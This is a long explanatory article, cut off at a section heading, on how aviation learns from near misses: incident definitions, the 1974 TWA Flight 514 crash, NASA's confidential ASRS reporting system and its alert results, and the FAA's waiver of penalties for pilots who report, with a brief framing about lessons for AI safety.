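# Aviation near misses and voluntary incident reporting: how much was learned without crashes, and what it suggests for AI

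## Accidents, incidents and near misses: the terms and the institutions

Commercial aviation learns from crashes, which specialist investigators have studied for more than a century. Airlines and regulators also study events that hurt nobody, such as two aircraft coming too close on a runway. They learn of these events from the people involved or from the data that aircraft record on ordinary flights. According to industry statistics cited in the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2022), US commercial aviation became more than 40 times safer over several decades. It is not obvious how much of that gain came from studying events that hurt nobody, or whether an industry can learn to be safe without crashes. People now ask the same about artificial intelligence, which many want to make safer before the equivalent of a crash happens.

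### One runway, three outcomes

The legal line between an accident and an incident depends almost entirely on harm. Under the US reporting rule, eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (1988), an aircraft accident is an occurrence in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged, between the first person boarding for a flight and the last person getting off. Serious injury includes a hospital stay of more than 48 hours, most broken bones and any injury to an internal organ. Substantial damage reduces the aircraft's strength or impairs the way it flies, and would normally need major repair. Dented skin, a broken wingtip and the failure of a single engine do not count. An incident is any other occurrence in the operation of an aircraft that "affects or could affect the safety of operations".

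"Incident" is a very wide category, and international rules call the worst part of it "serious incidents", in which the circumstances indicate a high probability of an accident. *30 years of investigating Serious Incidents* (2024), from the United Kingdom's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), quotes the international text as saying that the difference between an accident and a serious incident "lies only in the result". "Near miss" is the everyday name for an incident that could have become an accident but did not.

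A runway incursion is the incorrect presence of an aircraft, vehicle or person on the protected area where aircraft land and take off. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, lists five grades of severity in *Runway Incursions*. Category D incursions have no immediate consequence for safety. In category C there is ample time or distance to avoid a collision, in B there is significant potential for a collision, and in A a collision is narrowly avoided. The most severe grade is an accident.

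In the Los Angeles accident of February 1, 1991, a USAir Boeing 737 landed on a runway where a small SkyWest airliner was waiting for permission to take off. The collision killed all 12 people on the SkyWest aircraft and 22 on the 737, according to the NTSB's *Runway Collision of USAIR Flight 1493, Boeing 737 and Skywest Flight 5569*.

A near miss happened in Austin, Texas, in 2023. In dense fog, a controller cleared a Southwest 737 to take off and told a FedEx Boeing 767 to continue its approach to the same runway. The controller could not see the Southwest jet, and the tower had no equipment for detecting aircraft on the ground. The rules required two miles between the aircraft, but the 767 was only a mile and a half away when the 737 stopped on the runway for an engine check. The FedEx crew then saw the outline of the 737 through the fog and climbed away. According to the NTSB's *Runway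 Incursion and Overflight, Southwest Airlines Flight 708*, the jets came within 150 to 170 feet of each other, less than the length of the 767.

NASA ASRS's *The High Stakes of Runway Incursions* (2025), a newsletter that prints accounts from pilots and controllers, describes a milder incident. An Airbus A220 crew had read back an instruction to stop short of a runway, but after being told to follow another aircraft, they taxied onto it. They found traffic blocking the way off and began to suspect they had no permission to be there. The captain noticed a small landing light on the approach. The arriving aircraft was told to go around, meaning to abandon the landing and climb, and the A220 moved off.

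At both Los Angeles and Austin, a controller with a mistaken picture of the traffic had one aircraft standing on a runway while another was about to land on it. Thirty-four people died at Los Angeles and none at Austin, in large part because a crew at Austin saw the shape of the other aircraft in time.

Deciding that an accident "could" have happened takes judgement. Hong Kong's investigators, the AAIA, work out the most credible way an incident might have got worse, then consider how many defences were left to stop it. Visible damage is a poor guide, as a 2017 incident in Belfast shows. Someone had entered an outside temperature of −52°C into a Boeing 737's flight computer instead of 16°C. The error, together with a routine reduction in thrust, left the engines producing 60% of their maximum. The aircraft hit a 36-centimetre-tall runway light just past the end of the runway and flew on to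 Corfu undamaged. It was saved by flat ground that was clear of obstacles. Britain's AAIB, which investigated, judged that the result could have been catastrophic if an engine had failed at the wrong moment.

### Who investigates and who can punish

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, writes the standards for investigations, and national authorities apply them. Its rules date from 1951 and originally dealt with accidents; an amendment in 1992 added the duty to report and investigate serious incidents. ICAO does not punish anyone, and its definition of "causes", reproduced in CAA Sri Lanka's *Aircraft Accident and Incidents*, states that identifying a cause does not assign fault or liability. ICAO also seems to have limited power over governments. Mark Searle, director of safety at IATA, the airlines' trade association, reported in *The Safety Paradox*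 (2026) that only 63% of accident reports from 2019 to 2023 met the commitments that states had made under the international convention.

In the United States the investigator is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency. Airlines must notify it at once of any accident and of certain serious incidents, including a runway incursion in which a crew has to act immediately to avoid a collision. The NTSB determines a probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot order those changes or punish anyone. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1991) made 18 recommendations to the head of the FAA after Los Angeles. After Austin, the NTSB made seven new recommendations to the FAA and, because it could not order changes, had to repeat five old ones.

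The FAA does have that power. It writes and enforces the rules for US civil aviation, and it can fine pilots or suspend their licences. It also runs air traffic control, so it may itself be partly at fault when something goes wrong on a runway. The NTSB blamed the Los Angeles collision partly on the FAA's poor oversight of its own control towers, and listed the FAA's failure to require ground-detection equipment among the contributing causes at Austin.

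A pilot who reports a mistake to the FAA is reporting it to the body that can punish it. When the FAA first tried to collect incident reports itself, it promised not to use them against the people who sent them, but pilots and others in aviation still had misgivings. According to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, the FAA therefore turned to the space agency NASA, a research organisation with no power over anyone's licence. Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects confidential, voluntary incident reports and is partly funded by the FAA. The FAA may not ask who sent a report, and NASA may not reveal it. The arrangement does not cover accidents or crimes. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, NASA forwards reports of accidents to the NTSB, and reports of crimes to the FAA and the Department of Justice.

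NASA's neutrality limits its role. Linda Connell explained in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* that the system does not demand corrective action or check whether anyone has taken it, because any appearance of bias could discourage people from reporting. NASA can warn the FAA and the airlines of a hazard, but they decide how to respond.

### Crash investigations, reports and flight data

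Crash investigations go deeper than anything else in aviation. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, gave Congress an analysis that was detailed in places to tenths of a second. A controller told the helicopter crew to pass behind the airliner, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked the words "pass behind that". The controller and the aircraft on the frequency had exchanged 29 transmissions in the last two minutes. Investigators also ruled out other explanations, including crew fatigue, mechanical failure and the weather. Such investigations show other people what to look for in their own records. Aviation Week's *Your Next Accident May Be Hiding In Your Data* points out that a warning sign is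 easier to find once a tragedy has shown what it looks like. But each investigation concerns a single event. The wreckage holds no evidence of how many other crews came close to the same collision, and the people best placed to explain their decisions are often dead.

NASA received 9,868 voluntary incident reports in September 2025 alone, more than half from airline and air-taxi pilots. These reports are valuable because the people who write them survived and can explain what happened. A pilot can describe what the crew expected, misheard or overlooked, and how they noticed the danger and got out of it. Reading many reports together can reveal a common hazard. William Monan (1992) reviewed 141 of them and concluded that the everyday instruction to "hold short" of a runway could be among the most serious hazards in air traffic communication. But each report is one person's account, and NASA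 states in *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify reports and cannot confirm their details. People also report only what they noticed. A book review published by the London School of Economics (LSE) includes the example of a controller who almost confuses two call signs and may come close to disaster without realising it. And since reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports may mean more danger or just more willingness to report.

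Flight-data monitoring can reveal problems that nobody noticed or admitted. An airline routinely collects measurements from ordinary flights, and software searches them for exceedances, the moments when a value passes a preset limit. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004) gives the example of a descent rate of more than 1,000 feet per minute on approach. The software can also take the same measurement on every flight, which shows analysts what is normal. The FAA found pooled data more useful than the details of one flight for tracing causes. If every type of aircraft descends too fast at one airport, for instance, the airport's procedures are more likely to be the cause than the pilots. But the data don't explain why a crew acted as it did. An aircraft may seem to have strayed badly from its approach path when its crew was correctly switching to a parallel runway. Airlines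 therefore often let a trusted colleague, usually a captain from the pilots' union, ask the crew what happened. The software also detects only what someone thought to measure. A jet that takes off normally while another aircraft strays onto the far end of the runway, for example, may not exceed any limit.

The FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006) calls flight data the "airplane perspective" and crews' reports the "pilot perspective". It also notes that exceedances in flight data and crews' reports share a limitation, since both require something to have gone at least slightly wrong. To see how crews handle trouble that never gets that far, some airlines send trained observers to sit in the cockpit on scheduled flights.

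### Fewer crashes to study

In 2005 the world's airlines had one accident for every 268,703 flights. By 2025, Searle reports, they had one for every 760,000. Fatal accidents are rarer still. US airlines had 24 between 2000 and 2010 and five between 2011 and 2021, by the count in Aviation Week's *Advancing The Safety Of All Who Fly*. As crashes become rarer, they provide less evidence for further improvements. "Learning only from rare events means that learning only occurs rarely," as Flight Safety Foundation's *The Need for Learning From All Operations* (2022) puts it. Searle suspects that some states have lost the capacity to investigate accidents properly because they so seldom have to.

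Investigators have partly adapted by giving incidents the full investigations they once reserved for crashes. Between mid-2003 and mid-2023 the AAIB carried out 126 full investigations of accidents in commercial flying (including a few emergency-service flights) and 279 of incidents. It made safety recommendations in 65 of the accident cases and 116 of the incident cases. Accident investigations were somewhat more likely to produce recommendations, at 52% against 42%, but incidents supplied nearly two-thirds of the cases that did. The figures don't measure how useful each recommendation was, though some were clearly very useful. In 2007 an Airbus A340 lost power in one engine and then began to lose it in another, because fuel had stopped moving between its tanks and no warning had sounded. It landed safely in Amsterdam. The investigation led to redesigned fuel systems on the A340 and the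 much larger A380, and to a new requirement for independent low-fuel warnings on large aircraft.

The AAIB has found incidents easier to investigate than accidents in some respects. The aircraft is usually intact, its data are easy to retrieve and the crew can describe what they saw and did. Public pressure and fear of blame are also lower.

Most incidents never get a full investigation, so people tend to count them instead. US airports had more than 1,600 runway incursions in 2025, according to AVweb's *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025*. The total was about 1% lower than the year before, but incursions in the severe categories, A and B, rose by 44% combined, so the year looks slightly safer or much more dangerous depending on which figure is used.

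Even a careful count of incidents can be misleading without a base rate, which is how often aircraft were in the situation. The Flight Safety Foundation gives the example of two imaginary sectors of airspace, Blue and Red. In Blue, 70% of incidents happen while aircraft are climbing or descending, compared with 50% in Red. Workshop audiences usually pick Blue as the sector with the bigger problem. But aircraft in Blue spend 70% of their flight time climbing or descending, so an hour of it is no riskier there than an hour of level flight. In Red they spend 10% of their time that way, so an hour of climbing or descending is nine times as likely to produce an incident as an hour of level flight. Incident reports alone are not enough to calculate these rates, because the flight hours have to come from records of all flights, including the great majority without incidents.

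## Flight 514 and NASA's reporting system

One night in October 1974, a United Airlines crew was approaching Dulles airport, outside Washington. They were expecting a different runway when a controller cleared them for an approach to runway 12. An approach clearance allows a crew to begin the published procedure for descending to a runway. The chart for that procedure gives a minimum altitude for each stretch. The captain saw 1,800 feet on the chart and descended to that altitude. The landing was uneventful. The crew went over the chart afterwards and realised they had been at 1,800 feet about 25 miles from the airport, where the minimum was 3,400 feet because of the mountains below.

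United had started a programme that January under which pilots could report mistakes to the company without giving their names, and the crew reported this one. NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975) describes the airline's response without naming it, but a later NASA paper, *ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, identifies it as United. The airline contacted the FAA at Dulles tower, and its representative understood that controllers would in future give this clearance only when flights were about 30 miles from the airport, and would watch them on radar when they had time. United also asked several other pilots to read the chart. All of them read it correctly, so the airline saw no need to recommend anything to the FAA. It did send its own crews a notice warning that "cleared for approach" generally left them on their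 own, and that they should check the other minimum altitudes before starting down to the last one.

Some retellings, including NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), leave out the contact with the tower and say only that United told its own pilots. The FAA's local staff knew something about the incident, but other airlines did not.

### The crash on Mount Weather

On December 1, 1974, about six weeks later, TWA Flight 514 was flying from Columbus, Ohio, to Washington National Airport. High crosswinds had stopped landings there, so the Boeing 727 diverted to Dulles. A controller directed it onto a line leading to runway 12 while it was still about 80 miles out. At 11:04 a.m. the aircraft was level at 7,000 feet and 44 miles from the airport, beyond the 30 miles that United thought it had agreed with the tower. The Dulles controller cleared it for the approach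 without mentioning an altitude. The captain announced that 1,800 feet was "the bottom", and the first officer began descending at once.

The chart's overhead view gave a minimum altitude of 3,400 feet for the stretch ending at Round Hill. Its side view left out Round Hill and showed only the 1,800-foot minimum that applied later. The United captain had looked at the side view and overlooked the 3,400-foot minimum. The TWA captain noticed it and, according to the cockpit recording, discussed it with his crew. He decided that it did not apply because he was not on that exact route and took the clearance as permission to descend.

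The ground ahead rose almost to 1,800 feet. In strong, gusting wind, the first officer let the aircraft sink slightly below that height. A warning horn sounded seven seconds before the aircraft hit the western slope of Mount Weather at about 1,670 feet, killing all 92 people on board. Both crews had aimed for the same altitude, so the near miss and the crash may have differed by little more than rough air and about a hundred feet.

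The crew and air traffic control had different understandings of who was responsible for keeping the aircraft clear of the ground. After years of flying under radar control, pilots were used to controllers taking them off published routes and clearing them to altitudes below those on their charts. The TWA crew believed that a controller would clear them for an approach only once their path was free of obstacles. The controllers' manual required an altitude restriction in such a case, but only for a "radar arrival", a term that nobody had defined. FAA witnesses testified that Flight 514 was not a radar arrival because the crew were doing their own navigation, which left the crew responsible for avoiding the mountain. The FAA did not routinely give pilots the controllers' manual. The pilots' own manual had once included an instruction to start down as soon as possible after receiving an approach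 clearance. The FAA deleted that sentence in May 1970 without marking the change, and some pilots never noticed.

The NTSB's five members disagreed about how much confusion contributed to the crash. Three blamed the crew's decision to descend, and attributed it to unclear procedures that led pilots and controllers to misunderstand each other's responsibilities. The other two saw no problem with the terminology. They thought the flight was plainly a radar arrival, the controller had failed to apply his manual, and the captain should have kept to the minimum altitude or asked the controller. About half an hour before the crash, another airline's captain had received a similar clearance and asked about it. The controller told him the minimum altitude and offered radar guidance, and he landed safely.

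The FAA had received warnings before United's report. The US Air Force had questioned the FAA's procedures in 1967. TWA itself wrote to the FAA in July 1970 and called the situation potentially disastrous. That December the FAA sent its controllers an internal notice about the possible misunderstanding, then cancelled it less than six months later. After the crash, FAA witnesses said they had not known that pilots might misunderstand the clearance, but the NTSB did not accept this.

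It is hard to say whether United's notice would have saved Flight 514 if TWA's pilots had received it. The notice addressed the captain's mistake, which was to think the clearance meant someone else had checked for mountains. But people at TWA had understood the ambiguity for more than four years, and one of their captains still misunderstood the clearance. Changing the controllers' procedures would have been a more reliable fix. The FAA did this after the crash by requiring controllers to include altitude restrictions in clearances of this kind.

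### Why pilots would not write to the FAA

At the NTSB's public hearing in early 1975, witnesses said that people kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. The witnesses wanted a system in which pilots and controllers could report hazards with immunity. A task force of senior pilots had already recommended an incident reporting programme to the Secretary of Transportation in the early 1970s, according to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), a law-journal history. The task force thought that anonymity, and possibly immunity, would be fundamental to the programme. But it took a crash to get the programme started, even though the near miss six weeks earlier had exposed the same hazard.

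The FAA's own attempt to collect reports, the Aviation Safety Reporting Program, began in April 1975 and achieved almost nothing. Pilots distrusted its promises because they remembered a supposedly cooperative study of near midair collisions that the FAA had run in the 1960s and early 1970s. Contributors to that study believed the agency had kept the data to itself and had manipulated or omitted some of it. Most aviation organisations opposed the new programme from the start.

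Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center in California were already studying human error in flying. They wanted the data and, unlike the FAA, could not punish the people who supplied it. On August 15, 1975, the FAA and NASA signed a memorandum under which NASA would collect and analyse the reports as what both called an "honest broker". The memorandum promised confidentiality and a limited waiver of punishment, and set up an advisory group that included the system's users. The FAA then asked the main organisations of pilots, controllers and aircraft operators for support. They agreed to recommend the system to their members after winning changes, including the removal of airlines' names and aircraft models from the database. Years later Linda Connell, then the system's director, told AOPA, the association of aircraft owners and pilots, that it had mattered that the rules named NASA as the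 recipient rather than just a third party outside the FAA.

ASRS opened on April 15, 1976, and received 1,464 reports in its first three months. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, noted that about 99% of the senders gave enough detail for NASA to contact them. The designers had planned for 2,000 reports a year, but by 1979 ASRS was receiving more than 5,000. The change of recipient seems to have greatly increased reporting, but it coincided with the organisations' endorsement, so it can't explain the whole increase.

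### What happens to a report

The sender fills in a form online or on paper. The paper form has an identification strip across the top, with spaces for a name, an address, telephone numbers and the date and type of event. The boxes below it are for the sender's flying experience, the weather, the airspace, any evasive action and an estimate in feet of how far apart two aircraft were. There is a space for the type of aircraft, but senders are instructed not to give its registration or flight number. The most important part is a blank space where senders describe what happened in their own words.

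Many reports now reach NASA through the airlines. A number of airlines run their own reporting programmes, much like United's in 1974, and most of them pass reports on to NASA. *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* argues for having a national system as well, because companies may be tempted to suppress reports that embarrass them, and because the rest of the industry can't benefit from what they learn unless they share it.

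NASA stamps each form with the date and time it arrives. The staff forward any report of a crime or an accident with the sender's name still attached. Of the first 1,464 reports, 12 described accidents. NASA's lawyers reviewed one other report as a possible crime and decided that it did not describe one.

Two specialists then read the report within three days, according to *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a briefing by Hooey (2021), a later director. The staff include retired controllers and mechanics, and active and retired pilots. NASA bars them from holding continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline. In this first reading, the specialists look mainly for hazards that call for a quick warning. They also match reports of the same event, since a captain, a first officer and a controller may each have sent one.

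Analysts study some reports in more depth than others. Connell (2017), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, lists five kinds of incident that always get full analysis: near midair collisions, aircraft flying under control towards the ground, critical equipment problems, critical conflicts on the ground and loss of control. Flight 514 would have been the second kind if it had missed the mountain.

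NASA asks for the sender's name only so that an analyst can telephone if the account is unclear. In 1979 about 16% of reports needed a call, and analysts reached about 70% of those senders, so they discussed roughly one report in nine with its sender. The call has to happen early because NASA does not keep the sender's contact details afterwards.

The staff then de-identify the report. They detach the strip and post it back to the sender, who can use it to prove to the FAA that he or she reported in time. NASA keeps no record of the name. An analyst also goes through the rest of the report by hand, removing the names of people and companies and any other identifying details, and making dates and times less precise. A pilot's story may reveal who wrote it in less obvious ways, and spotting these clues depends on context, so it is harder to automate than deleting a name from a box on a form.

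What remains can go into a public database, which anyone has been able to search online since 2006. Some accounts also appear in NASA's monthly newsletter, CALLBACK, which gets more than 1.5 million reads a year. NASA's researchers use the reports to study particular problems, and the FAA, the NTSB and Congress can ask for a quick search of them.

By April 2026, ASRS had received more than 2.3 million reports and was generally receiving over 10,000 a month. In February 2026, a quieter month, it received 8,846. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent 53% of those reports, private and other general aviation pilots 16%, and flight attendants 15%. Controllers, mechanics and dispatchers each sent about 3%, and the remaining 8% came from the military and others.

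### From a report to a repair

When a report describes a hazard that someone could remove, NASA sends an alert message to whoever can act on it, often the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer. Eisenbraun records that in the early years analysts required the report to be credible, the danger to come from something other than negligence, and a fix to be technically feasible. Alerts are uncommon. NASA issued 36 in February 2026, about one for every 246 reports it received that month, and 13 of them concerned airports.

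One of the first alerts dealt with a hazard similar to the one that killed the people on Flight 514. A pilot was flying to Las Vegas on a moonless night under visual flight rules, which leave the pilot responsible for avoiding the ground. The controller cleared him to descend to 3,500 feet at his discretion, and he did so once he was past the mountains. The controller then turned him onto a new heading. The pilot saw obstruction lights ahead and asked for the minimum safe altitude. He had to ask three times before he learned that it was 4,800 feet, 1,300 feet above him. After landing, he was told that he had been responsible for avoiding the terrain even while a controller was steering him by radar.

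It was the second such report from Las Vegas, and nobody had been hurt in either incident. NASA alerted the FAA, whose regional office investigated and changed the procedure so that Las Vegas controllers would no longer assign altitudes below the legal minimum to aircraft flying under visual rules. The FAA then began considering similar changes nationwide. All of this happened within months of ASRS opening. In 1974, a similar warning had led to a notice from one airline to its crews and an informal understanding with a control tower.

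Many of the early repairs were small. A radio beacon at Georgetown, Ohio, was transmitting DEO in Morse code instead of GEO, the identifier on the charts, and a technician corrected it on May 27, 1976. Near Dallas, a controller told a pilot to descend "when Abels", meaning a point on the route called Abels, but the pilot heard "when able" and started down immediately. The FAA began renaming the point. At Pontiac, Michigan, so many pilots had tried to land on a taxiway beside the runway that the airport's recorded information included a warning about it. After the alert, "taxiway only" was painted on the pavement.

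The FAA did not always agree that there was a problem. Atlanta's airport had drawn the same complaint as Pontiac's, but the FAA's regional office thought the runway markings there were good enough.

A case from Spokane, Washington, showed a drawback of protecting people's identities. A pilot had swerved to avoid another aircraft while both were talking to the same controllers, who had given no warning. The FAA replied to NASA's alert that it could only guess what had happened without more detail, and suggested encouraging pilots to supply dates, times and altitudes. Billings and colleagues explained that NASA usually left out dates and times to spare the pilots and controllers involved any trouble. They wrote that the alert was meant to draw attention to a possible misunderstanding between pilots and controllers, not to a particular incident.

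### How often alerts bring action

NASA issued 130 alerts in the reporting system's first three months and had received 108 responses by mid-August 1976. In 70 of these, the recipient was acting on the problem or had already dealt with it, but in 19 of those cases work had begun before the alert arrived. The other 51 alerts, 39% of the total, could have prompted the action, though some of that action was still only planned.

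Opinions about the system's usefulness had split by 1979. The FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, wanted to cut back the waiver and said that the agency already knew about most of the problems ASRS identified. His regional directors, he said, were unanimous that it had given them no significant useful information that they lacked, and much of its data was nearly a year old and unverified. But the ASRS advisory group, in its evaluation that June, rated the system's performance from adequate to outstanding. Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Bond was defending the FAA's power to punish, and the advisory group, led by the president of a business-aircraft association, was defending a system that its members had helped to create. Still, the 19 repairs already under way in 1976 suggest that Bond's complaint had some basis.

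In *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, Corrie (1997) writes that a later joint evaluation by the FAA and NASA found that the alert process needed improvement. Corrie adds that the confidentiality that encouraged people to report also limited how much the process could be improved.

The fullest figures cover 2007 to 2016, when NASA sent 2,100 alerts and received 887 responses, so more than half of the alerts apparently went unanswered. The responses broke down as follows:

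| What the recipient replied | Share of 887 responses |
|---|---|
| Took action because of the alert | 21% |
| Began action because of the alert but had not finished | 12% |
| Had begun action before the alert arrived | 15% |
| Agreed with the alert but saw no problem | 7% |
| Was still investigating | 4% |
| Agreed on the facts but could not fix the problem | 3% |
| Disputed the facts | 21% |
| Had too little information to act | 13% |
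| Had no authority over the matter | 3% |
| Received it for information only | 1% |

Connell classes 62% of the responses as positive, the total of the first six rows. That is generous, since it includes recipients who saw no problem and others who could do nothing about it. A stricter count would include only the first two rows, where recipients said the alert led them to act. Those rows make up 33% of responses, or around 290 alerts, about one in seven of all those sent. The true figure may be higher, because some recipients who never replied may have fixed the problem, and NASA doesn't follow up to find out. About as many responses, 34%, disputed the facts or complained of too little information. Both are predictable when an alert is based on one person's unverified account with the identifying details removed.

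One in seven is still a few dozen repairs a year from a system that cannot order anyone to act. The count gives a corrected beacon the same weight as a redesigned procedure, and it leaves out slower effects, which are harder to trace. NASA says that ASRS had considerable input into the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation and tasks at critical stages of a flight. It also says that ASRS played a key part in developing crew resource management, the training that teaches crews to share information and challenge one another's mistakes. Many other people worked on both, and NASA concedes that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable".

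### What the reports cannot measure

ASRS does not present its database as a measure of how dangerous flying is. A pilot may report an incident to warn others or to get protection from a fine, or may be too embarrassed to report it at all. *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* acknowledges that such reports are subject to the "biases and fears" of the people who send them, and that they are not a representative sample of what happens in the air, although people sometimes treat them as one.

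The number of reports the system receives is a misleading measure of safety. The yearly total rose from about 5,000 in the late 1970s to 32,000 in 1997 and 91,970 in 2016, while flying became much safer. Presumably more people knew about the system, reporting became easier and airlines began forwarding reports in bulk. Controllers also came to send a much smaller share of the reports, though they surely hadn't stopped seeing mistakes. Controllers and their colleagues sent 34% of a sample of reports in 1976. By March 1996, the controllers' share was 3%, according to NASA (1996), and it remains at that level.

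Charles Billings, one of the founders, thought that careful study of people's accounts made incident reports valuable, and that counting the events would teach little. For some purposes, a single account is enough. One pilot who noticed the wrong Morse letters at Georgetown could get them corrected, no matter how many others had noticed and said nothing. But to work out how often crews misread an approach clearance, NASA would need both a base rate and the number of crews who misread a clearance, landed safely and never found out, as the United crew might have done if they had not looked at the chart again.

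## Protection for people who report: the US waiver and Denmark's 2001 law

A pilot who tells NASA about a mistake may be describing a violation for which the FAA could fine them or suspend their licence. The FAA has therefore promised not to use the report as evidence. It has also promised that if it learns of the mistake from someone else, it will usually waive the penalty for a person who reported in time. The two promises cover different situations and have different legal force, though people often call both "immunity".

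### The ban on using reports and the waiver of sanction

The current terms are in the FAA's official guidance, an advisory circular titled *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The FAA promises not to use any ASRS report, or information derived from one, to punish anyone, except in cases involving crimes or accidents. Federal regulations contain the same ban, which is hard to break because NASA removes identifying details from reports.

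The ban is little help to a pilot whose mistake other people saw. A controller may have watched it on radar, and the FAA is free to act on the controller's evidence. In that case the pilot needs the waiver of sanction, which has four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person is unqualified or incompetent.
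- The FAA has not found the person to have committed another violation in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that he or she sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or within ten days of the date when he or she became aware of it or should have.

The FAA reasons that filing a report shows a "constructive attitude", which tends to prevent future violations. But it waives only the fine or suspension. It can still investigate and find that the person broke the rules, and under the third condition, that finding rules out another waiver for the next five years. The waiver is also a weaker promise than the ban, because it rests on FAA policy, and the circular carries a notice that its contents do not have the force of law.

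### A misheard clearance

Suppose a private pilot is flying past a busy airport on June 1. Pilots need a controller's permission to enter the airspace around it. The controller tells the pilot to "remain clear", the pilot hears "cleared", and the aircraft cuts across a corner of the airspace. No other aircraft is nearby.

Suppose a pilot enters airspace without permission on June 1. If nobody else notices and the pilot later reports the mistake to NASA, the FAA has no case, because it cannot use the report. If the controller notices, tells the pilot over the radio and passes the radar recording to the FAA, the pilot has until June 11, ten days after learning of the mistake, to report it. The FAA can still find that the pilot entered the airspace without permission, but it will not impose a fine or a suspension if the pilot meets that deadline and has no recent violations.

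The deadline is less certain if the controller says nothing and the pilot first hears of the problem from an FAA inspector on June 28. Under the older rule, the ten days ran from the flight, so the pilot would have been too late. Talbot Martin, a lawyer advising AOPA members, recalls in *Time to file a NASA report* that many FAA officials granted the waiver anyway. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2011) made this official, so the pilot would now have until July 8. However, the FAA could argue that the pilot should have known on June 1, perhaps because a moving map in the cockpit showed the aircraft inside the boundary. A pilot who reports promptly avoids that argument.

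The table changes one fact at a time in the version where the controller notices.

| Change to the example | Does the FAA waive the penalty? | Can it use the report? |
|---|---|---|
| No change: an honest mistake, reported on June 9 | Yes | No |
| The pilot heard correctly and took the short cut anyway | No | No |
| The aircraft collides with another inside the airspace | No | Yes |
| The FAA found another violation two years earlier | No | No |
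| The FAA found another violation six years earlier | Yes | No |
| The pilot sent the report on June 15 | No | No |

Except after an accident or a crime, a report that does not qualify for the waiver does not harm the pilot, because the FAA still has to prove its case from the radar recording. A late report may even help a little, because the FAA considers a violator's attitude when it chooses a penalty.

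### The dispute of 1979

The waiver was much broader when ASRS opened in 1976. One timely report protected everyone involved in an incident, so a controller who reported a pilot's mistake also saved the pilot from punishment. People had five days to report. The FAA had 45 days from the incident to ask NASA whether anyone had reported it. If the FAA missed that deadline, or if NASA had a report, the FAA dropped the case. Crimes and accidents were always excluded, and the FAA could still punish recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct if it had evidence from another source.

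In March 1979 FAA head Langhorne Bond announced he would end what he called "blanket immunity". NASA would continue to protect people's identities, but the FAA would punish any violation it learned of by other means. Bond thought the waiver had destroyed the deterrent effect of enforcement. By his figures, the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and the waiver prevented another 116. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond did not expect the change to damage ASRS, partly because observers or third parties had sent six in ten of the reports about human error.

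John O'Donnell, president of the Air Line Pilots Association, replied that nobody would describe an incident in detail and then let the FAA build a case from it. O'Donnell misunderstood the plan, since the FAA would still not have seen the reports. But John Burton, the congressman whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, had already warned Bond that people who distrusted the agency might miss this point and stop reporting.

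Eisenbraun describes an earlier FAA scheme for reporting near misses between aircraft, which ran from 1968 to 1971. The FAA withdrew immunity after about a year, the number of reports fell dramatically, and the agency abandoned the scheme because it was no longer learning anything useful. This account comes from congressional testimony against Bond's plan, and pilots had other reasons to distrust the FAA at the time, so the withdrawal may not explain the whole fall.

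Bond's critics also disputed his figures. Burton calculated that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not query NASA within 45 days, and that another 40% involved faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures. ASRS managers examined about 3,300 of the FAA's queries from 1978 and found matching reports for only 175. In 21 of those cases the waiver did not apply, for instance because the act was deliberate, but FAA staff apparently did not know the rules well enough to proceed. These figures are broadly consistent with Bond's, because the waiver seems to have blocked about a quarter of possible cases against airline pilots but only a small share of the FAA's inquiries overall.

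After a hearing in April, Bond agreed to delay the change and work out its terms with the ASRS advisory group. They kept a narrower waiver and strengthened the ban on using reports by writing it into the regulations. The FAA has since relaxed two of the conditions.

| | 1976 | 1979 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the waiver | Everyone involved, if anyone reported | Only those who reported | Only those who reported |
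| Deadline | 5 days | 10 days | 10 days, counted from when the person knew or should have known |
| Earlier violations | No bar | None since the programme began in 1975 | None in the past 5 years |
| After a report | The FAA stops investigating | The FAA can still find a violation | The FAA can still find a violation |

By 1997 ASRS was receiving about six times as many reports a year as before the change. But Eisenbraun had predicted that the change might keep the number of reports up while altering their character. When each person needs a separate report for protection, one incident can produce several reports, and someone with an earlier violation has less reason to file one.

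The change may also have discouraged controllers. John Leyden, the president of their union, warned that they would be reluctant to report if doing so could implicate colleagues or pilots. Controllers had sent 44.5% of the first 14,000 or so reports, by one analyst's count, but their share had fallen to 3% by 1996. Much else had happened by then, including the dismissal of more than 11,000 striking controllers in 1981, so it is hard to say how much the narrower waiver contributed to the decline.

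### Programmes run by airlines

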